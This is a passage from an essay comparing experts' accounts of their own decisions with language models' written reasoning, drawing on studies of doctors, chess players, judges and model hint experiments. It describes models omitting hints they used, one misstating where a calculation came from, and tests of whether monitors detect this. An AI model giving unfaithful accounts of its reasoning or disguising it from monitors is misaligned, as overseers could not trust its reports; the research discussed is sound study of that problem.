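A related objection is that people may not be in a position to know what influenced them. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to commentators, discuss an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. A couple at a romantic dinner deny that the lighting affected their behavior. An experimenter who has watched many couples under bright and dim lights may know that it did, but this couple has only one level of lighting to judge from. Each shopper in the stocking study likewise saw only one arrangement. *Telling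 Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that skeptics have tested the wrong thing, because they expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process instead of the process itself.

These objections may show that the shoppers were honest and even that they understood their own choices. They do little to make the shoppers' explanations useful to a learner, because a learner who believed that a shopper chose for quality would still predict the wrong pair once someone rearranged the table. The objections also do not apply to experts who judge many varied cases in a row, since those experts can see how their answers change with the facts.

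### Thirty-five doctors and 130 patients

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, to read 130 imaginary cases on a computer and rate how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each patient. Each case had 13 cues, such as cholesterol level, age, smoking and the patient's attitude to treatment. The researchers generated the cues so that no two were strongly correlated, then fitted a separate formula to each doctor's ratings. As soon as the doctors finished, an interviewer asked them whether each cue had made them more or less likely to prescribe and how much it had influenced their decisions, on a scale from 0 to 10.

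The interviews covered 34 doctors, and 33 produced usable ratings. These are the results for seven of the cues:

| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Significant effect in that direction (of 33) | Median stated weight (0 to 10) | Average fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
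| Hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Patient is male | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

The doctors were right about the most important cue, but their reports were a poor guide to the rest. They gave family history and diabetes the same median weight, but diabetes had an average effect two and a half times as large. The average doctor claimed to use about ten of the 13 cues, while about four had a statistically significant effect.

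When a doctor said that a cue had no bearing on the decision, its fitted weight was usually close to zero, but the weight of a cue that a doctor said mattered a great deal could be large or close to zero. A trainee could therefore trust "I ignore the patient's job" more than "I take family history into account".

The doctors tended to claim too many cues, whereas the models in the hint experiment usually erred by leaving the hint out. Part of this difference probably comes from how researchers asked. The doctors were given a list of medically sensible cues, which made it easy to say yes to too many, while the models had to mention the hint unprompted in their own words, which made it easy to leave out. Each method is good at exposing a different kind of error, so the results do not show that experts and models are equally unfaithful.

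Evans and colleagues think that the doctors knew which risk factors were relevant but could not weigh so many at once. In a doctoral thesis that tested doctors on several kinds of decision, Harries likewise found that about four of 12 or 13 cues influenced the average doctor. The doctors' stated policies also agreed with one another more than their tacit policies did, as one would expect if the doctors were partly describing how their profession says such decisions should be made. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why Claude described carrying the 1.

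The doctors seem to have answered candidly rather than giving the answers that would look best. Nineteen said they would be less likely to prescribe to a smoker, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some thought the drug would be wasted on a patient whose smoking was the greater danger. Others wanted to withhold treatment until the patient changed, or asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. Eleven doctors did in fact mark smokers down. The doctors' candor suggests that their false claims about family history were mostly confabulation. Wilson and Dunn argue more generally in *Self-Knowledge*, a 2004 review, that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to them than because they hide things from themselves.

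### Whether experts recognize their own policies

A doctor might know their own policy but be bad at expressing it in numbers. In 1989 the psychologists Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tried an easier test, in which they asked people to pick out their own policy from a set, each written as a profile of cue weights. People did this so well that Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". They repeated the result in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). However, their subjects were students, and some said they had recognized their stated policy by remembering a particular number they had assigned.

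In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries and colleagues (2000) gave the test to 32 family doctors. The doctors had rated the cases ten months earlier, and the researchers drew the policies as bar charts, so remembering numbers was of little help. Each doctor looked at 12 charts of tacit policies, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. They then did the same with 12 charts of stated policies. Their picks included the right chart 48% of the time for tacit policies and 50% for stated ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

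Newell and Shanks count this as real self-insight in experts, and the result is hard to explain if the doctors knew nothing about how they decided. But the insight is modest, since a score of 48% is what we would see if about three in ten doctors recognized their policy and the rest guessed. A doctor could also recognize a chart from one unusual feature, such as a strong penalty for smoking, without knowing the other weights. And when a trainee asks for reasons, the doctor has to put them into words, without a set of charts to choose from.

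The second study by Harries and colleagues may explain the false claims. They hid the cues and had 30 doctors choose which ones to look at before each decision. The doctors' choices were similar to the weights they had stated, but both differed from the weights in their decisions. Doctors may therefore know what they pay attention to and mistake it for what influences their decisions. A doctor who says "I considered the family history" could be right, even if the decision would have been the same without it.

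Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers dispute what recognition can prove. In a commentary printed with Newell and Shanks's article, they argue that seeing the right chart might trigger a memory of a policy that the doctor had followed without being aware of it, so knowing the policy afterward does not show that this knowledge guided the decisions. Shanks and Newell accept that people may construct such knowledge later, and that even when someone reports it during a decision, it is hard to prove that it caused the decision. This matters less for a learner than for a theory of consciousness, because a trainee can use an accurate description of the policy wherever the doctor's knowledge came from.

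### Errors in the fitted formula

Policy capturing tests the expert's report against the formula, which it assumes is correct. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that both are attempts to reconstruct how the expert decided, and either can be wrong.

Rakow gave an example from an earlier study, in which a computer program estimated applicants' chances of a university place by combining seven cues. When Rakow's team analyzed the program's answers in the same way as those of human judges, only five of the cues appeared to have a reliable effect. By the usual standard, a statement that the program used seven cues would seem to be an overestimate, even though it was true.

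The same thing probably happened to some extent in the prescribing study. With 130 cases and 13 cues, a fitted weight must reach about 0.10 to 0.16 to be statistically significant, depending on how well the formula fits that doctor. A doctor who consistently gave family history a weight of 0.08 would usually appear not to use it. The average weight for family history was 0.06. If the seven doctors with significant weights accounted for all of that, their weights would average about 0.28, nearly twice the average for diabetes. More likely, some of the other 26 also used family history but gave it too little weight to detect.

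Statistical problems don't explain the whole gap either. Weak effects are equally hard to detect for every cue, so that difficulty cannot explain why doctors gave family history and diabetes the same importance when their average effects were so different. Harries tested and rejected the explanation that the pattern came from modeling judgments as a weighted sum.

Newell and Shanks identify several other ways the standard method can make experts look worse than they are. A fitted weight draws on every case, whereas the stated weight is a single answer given at the end, so an accidental slip in that answer is not averaged out. An expert may also take "How important is this?" as a question about the disease, when the researcher means it as a question about the expert's decisions. Keeping the cues uncorrelated can by itself create a gap between stated and fitted weights. A doctor who knows that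 heavy patients tend to have high blood pressure may look at body weight in some cases and blood pressure in others. Both cues would then have middling fitted weights, though the doctor would honestly rate both as very important. Reilly and Doherty found closer agreement between stated and fitted weights when they kept the natural correlations.

The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of cases. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two stockbrokers to rate 128 imaginary companies on 11 factors, then to divide 100 points among the factors by importance. One broker's points were extremely close to the weights in his decisions when Slovic measured how far each factor moved the average rating, but badly off when he measured the share of variation each factor explained. The second measure exaggerates the gap between major and minor factors because it squares the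 size of each effect. Slovic preferred the first measure partly because it agreed better with the brokers' points, which is a weak reason if the aim is to find out whether brokers understand their own decisions.

The broker who did well had chosen the 11 factors himself, as the fewest he could comfortably work with, and could give an elaborate rationale for each. Only six had a significant effect on his ratings when Slovic considered each factor separately. A few more mattered in combination with others. Slovic showed him graphs of three such combinations and asked him to explain them. One showed that he preferred a high dividend when profit margins were falling but a low one when they were rising. The broker replied that a company with good growth ahead usually keeps its money to invest, while a high dividend partly makes up for poor prospects. The graph may have helped him put real knowledge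 into words, but he had already seen the result he was explaining, so his answer could equally be a post hoc rationalization.

A later study of 13 professional stockbrokers found a correlation of only 0.34 between stated and fitted weights. Newell and Shanks cite contrary evidence from a study of 19 flight instructors, who described their policies in structured interviews. For 12 of them, the described policy predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did. Careful questioning therefore seems to recover much that a single round of ratings misses. In another experiment that Newell and Shanks cite, people rated their reliance on each cue after every judgment, and the ratings closely followed the fitted weights. Those people were novices learning a laboratory task, so the result may not hold for experts who formed their habits years ago.

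From evidence like this, Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing proof of unconscious influences on decisions. Many of their commentators thought this went too far. Jonathan Evans, the first author of the prescribing study, replied that the assumption of conscious decision making rests on folk psychology. Shlomi Sher and Piotr Winkielman argued that if people can report only part of what their minds do, some mismatches will remain however well researchers question them. They also noted that researchers who hope to find unconscious influences have a reason to ask questions that are poor at detecting awareness. Newell and Shanks agreed with this last point.

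The criticism does not rule out a weaker form of the parity view. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, where people recognized their own policies well, the fitted weights still predicted people's new judgments better than the weights they stated in almost every case, so the formula, whatever its faults, captured something that people had left out of their reports.

### Musicians and chess players

Two other studies of experts don't use fitted formulas. In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay gave professional musicians short clips of the top three finalists in international competitions and asked them to guess who had won. Nearly all the musicians said that sound mattered most. Yet they picked the winner nearly half the time from silent video and did no better than chance, which is one in three, from sound alone.

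The finding suggests that the original juries were swayed by what they saw. But Tsay did not ask the juries for their reasons, and the musicians' remark about sound was a general opinion, not an explanation of a particular guess. In 2018 Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner reproduced the effect with Tsay's clips but did not find it reliably with new ones. Tsay's study therefore only weakly supports the claim that experts misreport their reasons.

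*Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, compares experts' reports with their behavior more directly. They gave strong chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate in five moves and a less familiar way to do it in three. Players who found the familiar solution said they were looking for a shorter one, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, similar players found the shorter one.

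Where someone looks is an imperfect guide to what they are thinking, and the players were describing a search rather than giving reasons for a move. Still, the result makes it less reassuring that the doctors seemed to know what they paid attention to, because these players were also experts reporting on their attention in their own field, and their reports were wrong.

### The double-standard argument

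In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues use the limits of human self-knowledge to argue that critics often hold machines to an unfair standard. When a judge or doctor explains a decision, we accept an account in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons without asking to inspect the brain that produced it. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for an algorithm, and that critics who also demand to see its inner workings want something no human decision-maker could supply.

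Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and draw consequences for automated transport. A higher standard can be useful in cases like the one Barez and colleagues imagine, where a self-driving car mistakes a cyclist for a sign. "I saw no obstacle" might be an adequate answer from a human driver, because other people know roughly how human sight fails and what to do about it. Engineers can't rely on that shared background with the car, so they need to know which part failed, and the same fault may be present in every car that runs the software.

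The difficulty of testing people also counts against applying one standard to models and human experts. A researcher can give a model the same case hundreds of times with one detail changed, and the model will not remember the earlier versions or get tired. The two brokers in Slovic's study each needed about ten hours to rate 128 companies once. If a model's reasons are easy to check and a doctor's are not, requiring the check only for the model is not necessarily unfair.

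Even if experts and models are equally unfaithful, it doesn't follow that both kinds of rationale should be accepted, because treating them equally could also mean checking both. People who rely on a doctor usually have more to go on than the doctor's explanations, such as years of training and a record of results, and they may trust the doctor's decisions without believing every reason. Evans and colleagues warned that lectures and textbooks can teach doctors which factors matter without changing what they prescribe. They called for clear guidelines and tools for calculating risk, and did not conclude from their results that doctors' reasons were good enough.

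## The view that both kinds of self-report carry real information

A loan officer who gives a false reason for one refusal may give accurate reasons for many others. Some researchers therefore ask when people and models report their reasons accurately, not whether they do in general. They concede much to the critics. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that a person's account of their own thinking may be flawed if readers take it as a complete and objective description. They suggest that critics and defenders of such accounts may simply expect different things from them.

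### Thinking aloud and explaining afterward

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the best-known account of these conditions for people, based on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to, and new items soon displace them. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to find an item there before reporting it. People can therefore report a step in their thinking only if they attended to it at the time, and they report it best while it is still in short-term memory.

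For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to keep track of intermediate results such as 315 (7 × 45) and can say them aloud, whereas someone who adds 3 and 4 recalls the answer, 7, and has no steps to report.

Thinking aloud means saying whatever comes to mind during a task, without explaining it. Ericsson and Simon argue that this may slow people down a little but does not otherwise change how they think. Asking for reasons changes their thinking, because they must then consider things they would have ignored. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) draws the same contrast. A general question after a long series of cases, such as "How did you do these tasks?", is especially risky. People have forgotten most of the details by then, and may answer from what they know about how the task should be done.

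Leading questions also make self-reports less reliable. If an interviewer asks, "Did you consider the repayment record?", the officer can say yes without remembering anything. Mentioning the record unprompted while reading the file is much better evidence that the officer considered it.

Ericsson and Simon used this account to reinterpret the studies Nisbett and Wilson had collected. In some, people had nothing relevant to remember. For example, a student who had read only one version of the story about the drowned baby could not recall how another version would have felt. In most of the studies, the question also came too late for people to answer from short-term memory.

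They also pointed out a neglected result in Maier's two-cord experiment. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported Maier's hint, while those for whom the solution had come all at once did not. This fits the theory, although remembering the hint in itself gives a person an extra step to describe.

Reports made during a task can match behavior very closely. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before sorting each card, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. This is limited evidence of self-knowledge, since stating a rule may commit a person to following it. The participants were also learning a simple laboratory task, not practicing a profession.

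The theory helps explain why the doctors in the prescribing study, who rated the cues only after all 130 cases, gave less accurate reports than the novices who rated them after every judgment. Doctors might also report more accurately if an interviewer asked them about one patient at a time.

However, thinking aloud shows what information people attend to, not how much it affects them. Harries and colleagues found that family doctors' attention to information did not match its influence on them.

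Thinking aloud also produces an incomplete record. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who called such a record "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If an officer thinks aloud and never mentions the applicant's address, a trainee should not conclude that the address had no effect.

### A guided interview about a swapped photograph

Thinking aloud doesn't help once a decision is over. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested whether careful questioning could recover more of a past choice than asking "why?" They repeated the choice-blindness experiment, in which researchers secretly swap photographs, with 30 management and engineering students who had no expertise in judging faces.

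Each student was to receive three swapped photographs. For two of them, the experimenter asked, as in the original experiment, why the student had chosen that face. The other photograph stayed face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes.

In these interviews, the interviewer helped the student picture the moment of choice again, then asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" but never "why?" When students began to justify the choice, the interviewer led them back to what they had actually done. Some said they had compared the faces feature by feature, and others said they had imagined meeting the two women. One described mentally laying one face over the other, like a tracing.

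Students noticed the swap in 20 of 25 guided trials (80%) and 16 of 48 unguided ones (33%). These figures include students who identified the photograph only with some prompting, after hearing about the trick. If we count only those who noticed at once or who readily identified the photograph at the end, the figures are 68% and 19%. The guided students detected the swap more often even though they had gone much longer without seeing the photograph.

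People can therefore remember more about a choice than they use when someone simply asks them why they made it. It is much less clear whether they can also report their reasons. To notice the swap, a student only had to remember the face, and the interviewer had repeatedly asked the student to picture it. The experiment had no comparison group that pictured the faces without describing how they had chosen, so picturing them may explain the whole improvement.

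Petitmengin and colleagues agree that this repeated recall led students to notice the swap. They argue that if the students remembered the moment accurately, their descriptions of how they chose were probably accurate too. But a student could remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about why they found it more attractive. As a better check, Petitmengin and colleagues suggest comparing what people say about where they looked with recordings of their eye movements. Bilalić and colleagues used this method to find that chess players were wrong about their own search.

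The interviewer also knew which photographs were swaps and could have unintentionally given hints. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewer never suggested what was in the photograph, and that readers can check this in the transcripts.

The method would be hard to use routinely with experts. The students took about three seconds to choose a face, but the shortest interview took 17 minutes. They also did not learn to use the method alone, since one guided interview did not help them notice later swaps.

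### Reasoning that a model needs to write down

A language model can also answer some questions immediately but has to work through others. It can recall that 3 + 4 = 7 without writing anything, but for a longer calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with scratch paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that asking a model to think out loud puts more of the relevant computation into words. If a model needed to write to reach its answer, the text must have been part of the computation, and a reader may be able to learn from it how the model got there.

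METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiment was a version of the hint experiment with hints of varying difficulty:

1. METR collected hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts.
2. It gave the model the problem again with a clue to the answer. A model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue, because it could hardly have guessed the number.
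3. It measured how confidently the model could solve each clue without writing anything. A model could read off a professor's opinion at once. Other clues took work, such as an email stating that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser.
4. It checked whether the model's reasoning either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out.

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of those runs in which the reasoning plausibly did neither of the things in step 4.

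This nearly perfect result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. In METR's example, a model gets the clue "7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this reasoning as faithful because it shows the whole calculation, even though it misstates where the calculation came from. When METR required models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. A trainee could learn from such text how a model calculated something, but not always why it did so.

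METR also tested whether a reader could tell, without being told, that a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well with clues so easy that the models often did not mention them. However, the runs with clues used problems that the models could not solve, while the runs without clues used problems that they sometimes could, so some of o3's success may have come from judging how hard the problem was.

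*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes, reasoning does not have to be faithful as long as a reader can use it to detect the behavior they care about. That may be enough for someone who knows what to look for. But a trainee asks for reasons because they do not know what mattered, so they are more likely to miss an influence that the text only hints at.

METR's findings are compatible with Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, because Anthropic made the question harder, while METR made the hint harder. Writing down an easy hint doesn't help a model, however hard the question is. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a related point about the experiments of Turpin and colleagues, which disproved the simple picture that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. That picture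 is much closer to the truth when a clue takes several written steps to use.

The result therefore offers little protection against the influences that would most mislead a trainee, because a model does not need written steps to be affected by an applicant's religion or a short stay at an address. Its text may reliably show how it calculated the ratio of debt to income but still be a poor guide to whether that ratio decided the case.

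Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to make the models use them. METR recognized that this prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more often. It reports that the results held up under modest attempts to get the models to disguise their reasoning.

### Models that learn to predict their own behavior

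Written reasoning can be informative even if a model has no self-knowledge, just as scratch paper can show how someone did a sum. Some researchers make the stronger claim that models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of their own decision process that an observer could not infer from their behavior.

How much privileged access people have is disputed. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (National Humanities Center, 2011) describes a theory that people work out what they think much as they work out what others think. In this theory, their only advantage is some extra evidence, such as their own inner speech and mental images. An experiment therefore shows privileged access only if the person or model does better than a well-informed outsider.

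Felix Binder and colleagues made this comparison for models in *Looking Inward* (2024). They found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict that same behavior. The tasks were artificial. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) later questioned how to interpret such results. They tested models' judgments about language and concluded that models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves came largely from similarity, since similar models tend to predict one another well and each model is most similar to itself.

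Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found stronger evidence by letting a model's behavior move away from what it had learned to say about itself. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, multiple-choice questions that included a hint, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained the model on the results to predict how its answer would change without the hint. The training also penalized changes in the model's ordinary answers, but some changed anyway.

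The training examples for those questions were out of date. For example, the model might originally have answered A with the hint and B without it, but now answer B either way. The examples still taught it to say that removing the hint would change its answer. If the model had only learned to imitate them, it would keep saying so.

When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation fit the new behavior better 79% of the time. In separate experiments, the figure was 82% for moral judgments about stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request.

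Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the original model on the first model's behavior and explanations. This copy correctly predicted the effect of the hint on the first model in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the first model's predictions about itself. The researchers also taught a model new answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them, and it correctly predicted the effect of the hint on 90.5% of those questions.

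The effect held only under some training conditions. It disappeared when Guo and colleagues stopped penalizing changes in behavior, and the explanations then matched the old behavior better than the new. When they controlled what share of training labels agreed with the model's current behavior, the effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%. They also found some evidence against their explanation of when the effect occurs.

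The main limitation for a trainee is that models do not seem to have this ability without special training. Before training, the same model gave the right explanation only 14 to 18% of the time. Guo and colleagues worked mainly with this one small model, and trained each version on a single task with a single kind of cue. The models also answered a fixed question about a cue the researchers had already chosen, whereas a trainee who asks "Why did you refuse this loan?" is asking the model to find the important cue itself.

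### Whether an accurate report comes from the decision process

A report can be right by luck, or because the real cause is also the obvious one. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore ask whether a report is grounded as well as faithful. A report is faithful if it matches how the model decides, and grounded if it also comes from the process that produced the decision.

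To rule out the possibility that accurate self-reports were just good guesses, the researchers gave models preferences that common sense could not predict. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights on five attributes, such as noise and price, but the model saw only which option each character preferred. The researchers then used regression to estimate the weights behind the model's choices, as in policy capturing. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what weights it had used.

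The model learned to make good choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' true weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had never trained it to report its weights. Smaller versions of Qwen3 learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not improve in the same way, and the reports of two versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

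Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the model for the source of the difference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the later, more accurate version relied on preference information five or six layers earlier than the less accurate one. They suggest that this information has to be available early enough for the model's existing verbal abilities to use it. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter version reported its weights markedly better when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers.

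They also devised a way to test grounding without reading the reports. They trained small add-on modules for new characters on top of the two versions and measured how much each part of a module contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in 32 faithful models and 0.08 in 32 unfaithful ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. So the faithful models tended to use more of the same parts for both tasks.

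Because the two groups' scores overlapped, the test cannot show whether a particular model's report is grounded. The faithful models were all built on the later version and the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, so some of the difference could come from the extra training itself. Also, few real decisions are as simple as adding up five weighted attributes.

Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility that the faithful models with low scores are "correct confabulators", which report their preferences accurately through some process unconnected to the decision. Nisbett and Wilson explained people's accurate reports in much the same way. Such a report is still useful to a trainee, but it may stop being accurate when the expert or model decides for an unusual reason.

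### Why practiced decisions are hard to report

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts good reports when people work step by step and attend to each step. Experts often do not work this way, because with practice people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task and typically become about ten times faster. The steps then never enter short-term memory, so even someone who thinks aloud cannot report them.

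One of the experiments they cite shows this. People who had memorized pairs of items often said they had linked them through an item from an earlier list, but significantly fewer reported such links among those who practiced for ten more trials. Ericsson and Simon also mention that chess grandmasters considering their moves tend not to voice the information that leads them directly to the right one. This is a brief remark about one game, and memorizing pairs is very different from a professional skill, so the evidence about practicing experts is thin. But if the theory is right, a new loan officer who reads a file line by line will have more to report than a veteran who refuses the application at a glance. If a trainee then asks the veteran why, the answer may be the kind of inference that Ericsson and Simon warn about.

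One solution is to give the expert a case too unusual to decide at a glance, much as METR gave models clues they could not use immediately. The expert would have to slow down and would probably give a fuller report. But that report would describe how the expert handles unusual cases, which could be quite different from how they handle ordinary ones.

Models may become harder to read for a similar reason. METR measured how hard each clue was for a particular model, and a stronger model may immediately solve a clue that a weaker one has to work through in writing. As models improve, they may therefore write down less of how they make the same decision, unless developers train them to report it in some other way. Such training may work, because the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained gave more accurate reports with more practice.

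## The view that a rationale can teach without being faithful

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had not used that method. A child who followed the explanation would still get 95 and could add other numbers the same way. On the teaching view, a trainee needs only good reasons for a decision, meaning true facts about the case and a sound way of getting from those facts to the decision. They need not be the reasons that led the person or model giving them to that decision.

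On this view, experts don't need to know how they actually reached a decision, but the reasons they give must be good. A faithful account can teach the wrong thing, like that of the officer who misread the income. Student models can improve after training on invalid reasoning, but a human trainee who learns a bad argument will probably apply it to the next file.

### Reasons as arguments for other people

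In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade other people. This would explain why people give reasons that did not motivate them. Most accounts instead treat reasoning as a way to improve one's knowledge and make better decisions, but Mercier and Sperber point to evidence that it often distorts beliefs and leads to poor decisions.

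On this account, a loan officer who has to explain a refusal looks for a reason that will convince the listener, and two missed payments will convince almost anyone in lending. The answer may therefore be a good guide to what the profession accepts as grounds for refusal, even if it is a poor guide to the officer's own thinking. The listener is supposed to evaluate the argument, but a trainee can't yet do that well, so a weak argument that another officer would challenge may go unchallenged in training.

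The main rivals are "intellectualist" theories, according to which reasoning mainly helps individuals think better on their own. Mercier and Sperber (2019), who now call their theory "interactionist", concede that they have no developed explanation for the success of these theories. They suggest that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

Cushman (2020) raises a different difficulty in *Rationalization is rational*. A wish to persuade explains why people tell others a flattering story, but not, at first sight, why they come to believe it themselves. One possible answer is that believing the story makes them more convincing. Cushman accepts that persuasion is probably part of the explanation.

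### Learning the law from written opinions

Legal education has long fit the teaching view. Students read judges' written opinions to learn which facts a court treated as important and which rule it applied, and lawyers use the same opinions to advise clients and argue new cases. They can do this without knowing what led the judge to the decision. Zygmunt (2020), in *An intuitive approach to hard cases*, argues that all legal judgments rest on intuition. If so, students have been learning the law from justifications of conclusions that judges reached by intuition.

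A court decision teaches much less without an opinion. Juries have for centuries decided cases in secret (Burd and Hans, 2018), and a student who sees only the verdict learns who won but not what rule to apply next time. In *With no reason*, Zamir proposes letting the parties to a civil dispute agree, with the court's approval, to a ruling without reasons. This would ease the burden on courts, but students and later judges, who also use the reasons, would have no say in the agreement.

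Experimental evidence indicates that written legal reasons can omit something that affected the decision. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, asked 339 legal practitioners to interpret ambiguous rules in four invented cases. In one, they had to decide whether leaving out plastic dispensers of drinking water counted as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers and others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy influenced the practitioners' decisions in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons did not mention the facts that had aroused it. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found a similar omission in the written reasons of federal judges.

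A student who reads such reasons will learn arguments about the meaning of "littering" without learning to favor hikers. But sympathy can affect the stated rule as well as the outcome. Katz cites an experiment in which Chinese judges rationalized biased decisions by strategically interpreting vague standards, legal concepts and facts. Suppose one judge defines littering narrowly to help the hikers, and another defines it broadly to punish the smugglers. A student who reads both opinions learns two incompatible definitions and cannot see why they differ. Higher courts can resolve the conflict because they have the arguments in writing and can reject a bad one whatever its origin, but nobody reviews a loan officer's remarks to a trainee this way.

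### Rationalization as a useful fiction

Cushman argues that rationalization, which psychologists usually treat as an error, can also be a way to learn. A person who rationalizes acts first, then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often goes on to adopt them.

The argument starts from the fact that people often act from instinct, habit or social custom, without working out what is best. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences so that they usually lead to useful behavior. The behavior therefore contains information that the person may not consciously have. By inventing a reason for the behavior and believing it, the person can use that information in later thinking. Cushman calls the invented reason a "useful fiction".

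For example, custom in Fiji forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid them because it is the custom. If one of these mothers decides that she avoids them because they are dangerous, she is wrong about her motive. Her belief about the seafood is still mostly right, though the custom also covers some harmless species, and from it she can work out that she shouldn't feed the forbidden species to her baby or to sick people.

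A learner can do the same with other people's behavior. Another mother might notice that her neighbors avoid the seafood, assume they know it is dangerous, and adopt that belief. She can benefit even if the neighbors don't believe it themselves. Cushman also describes a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving. She might explain that she wanted to attack while her opponent was off balance. Even if she acted purely from habit, the explanation gives her a goal for planning other points, and a coach could give the same goal to a pupil.

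Any action fits many possible reasons, including absurd ones. Someone who recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people choose between such beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule recommends:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The probability of a belief given an action is proportional to how well the belief explains the action, multiplied by how likely the belief was beforehand. If someone recoils from an animal, the belief that it bites and the belief that it carries a crossbow would both explain the recoil, and only background knowledge rules out the crossbow. A trainee has little background knowledge about lending and may settle on an implausible reason for a loan officer's refusal. The officer knows far more, so even a reason the officer makes up is likely to be better than the trainee's guess.

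Other researchers published objections alongside Cushman's article. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford disputes how strong the evidence for rationalization is. Other commentators replied that rationalization need not be right on average, even if it evolved because it was useful, and that it probably does harm in many important areas of modern life. Cushman claims only that it helps on average and over time.

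The objection about modern life is serious for professional judgment because Cushman's argument depends on habits that experience has corrected. A tennis player finds out within seconds whether rushing the net worked, but a loan officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a bad habit of refusing certain people can last a whole career. If the officer then invents a reason for that habit, the invented reason has no particular use.

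### Reasons as commitments

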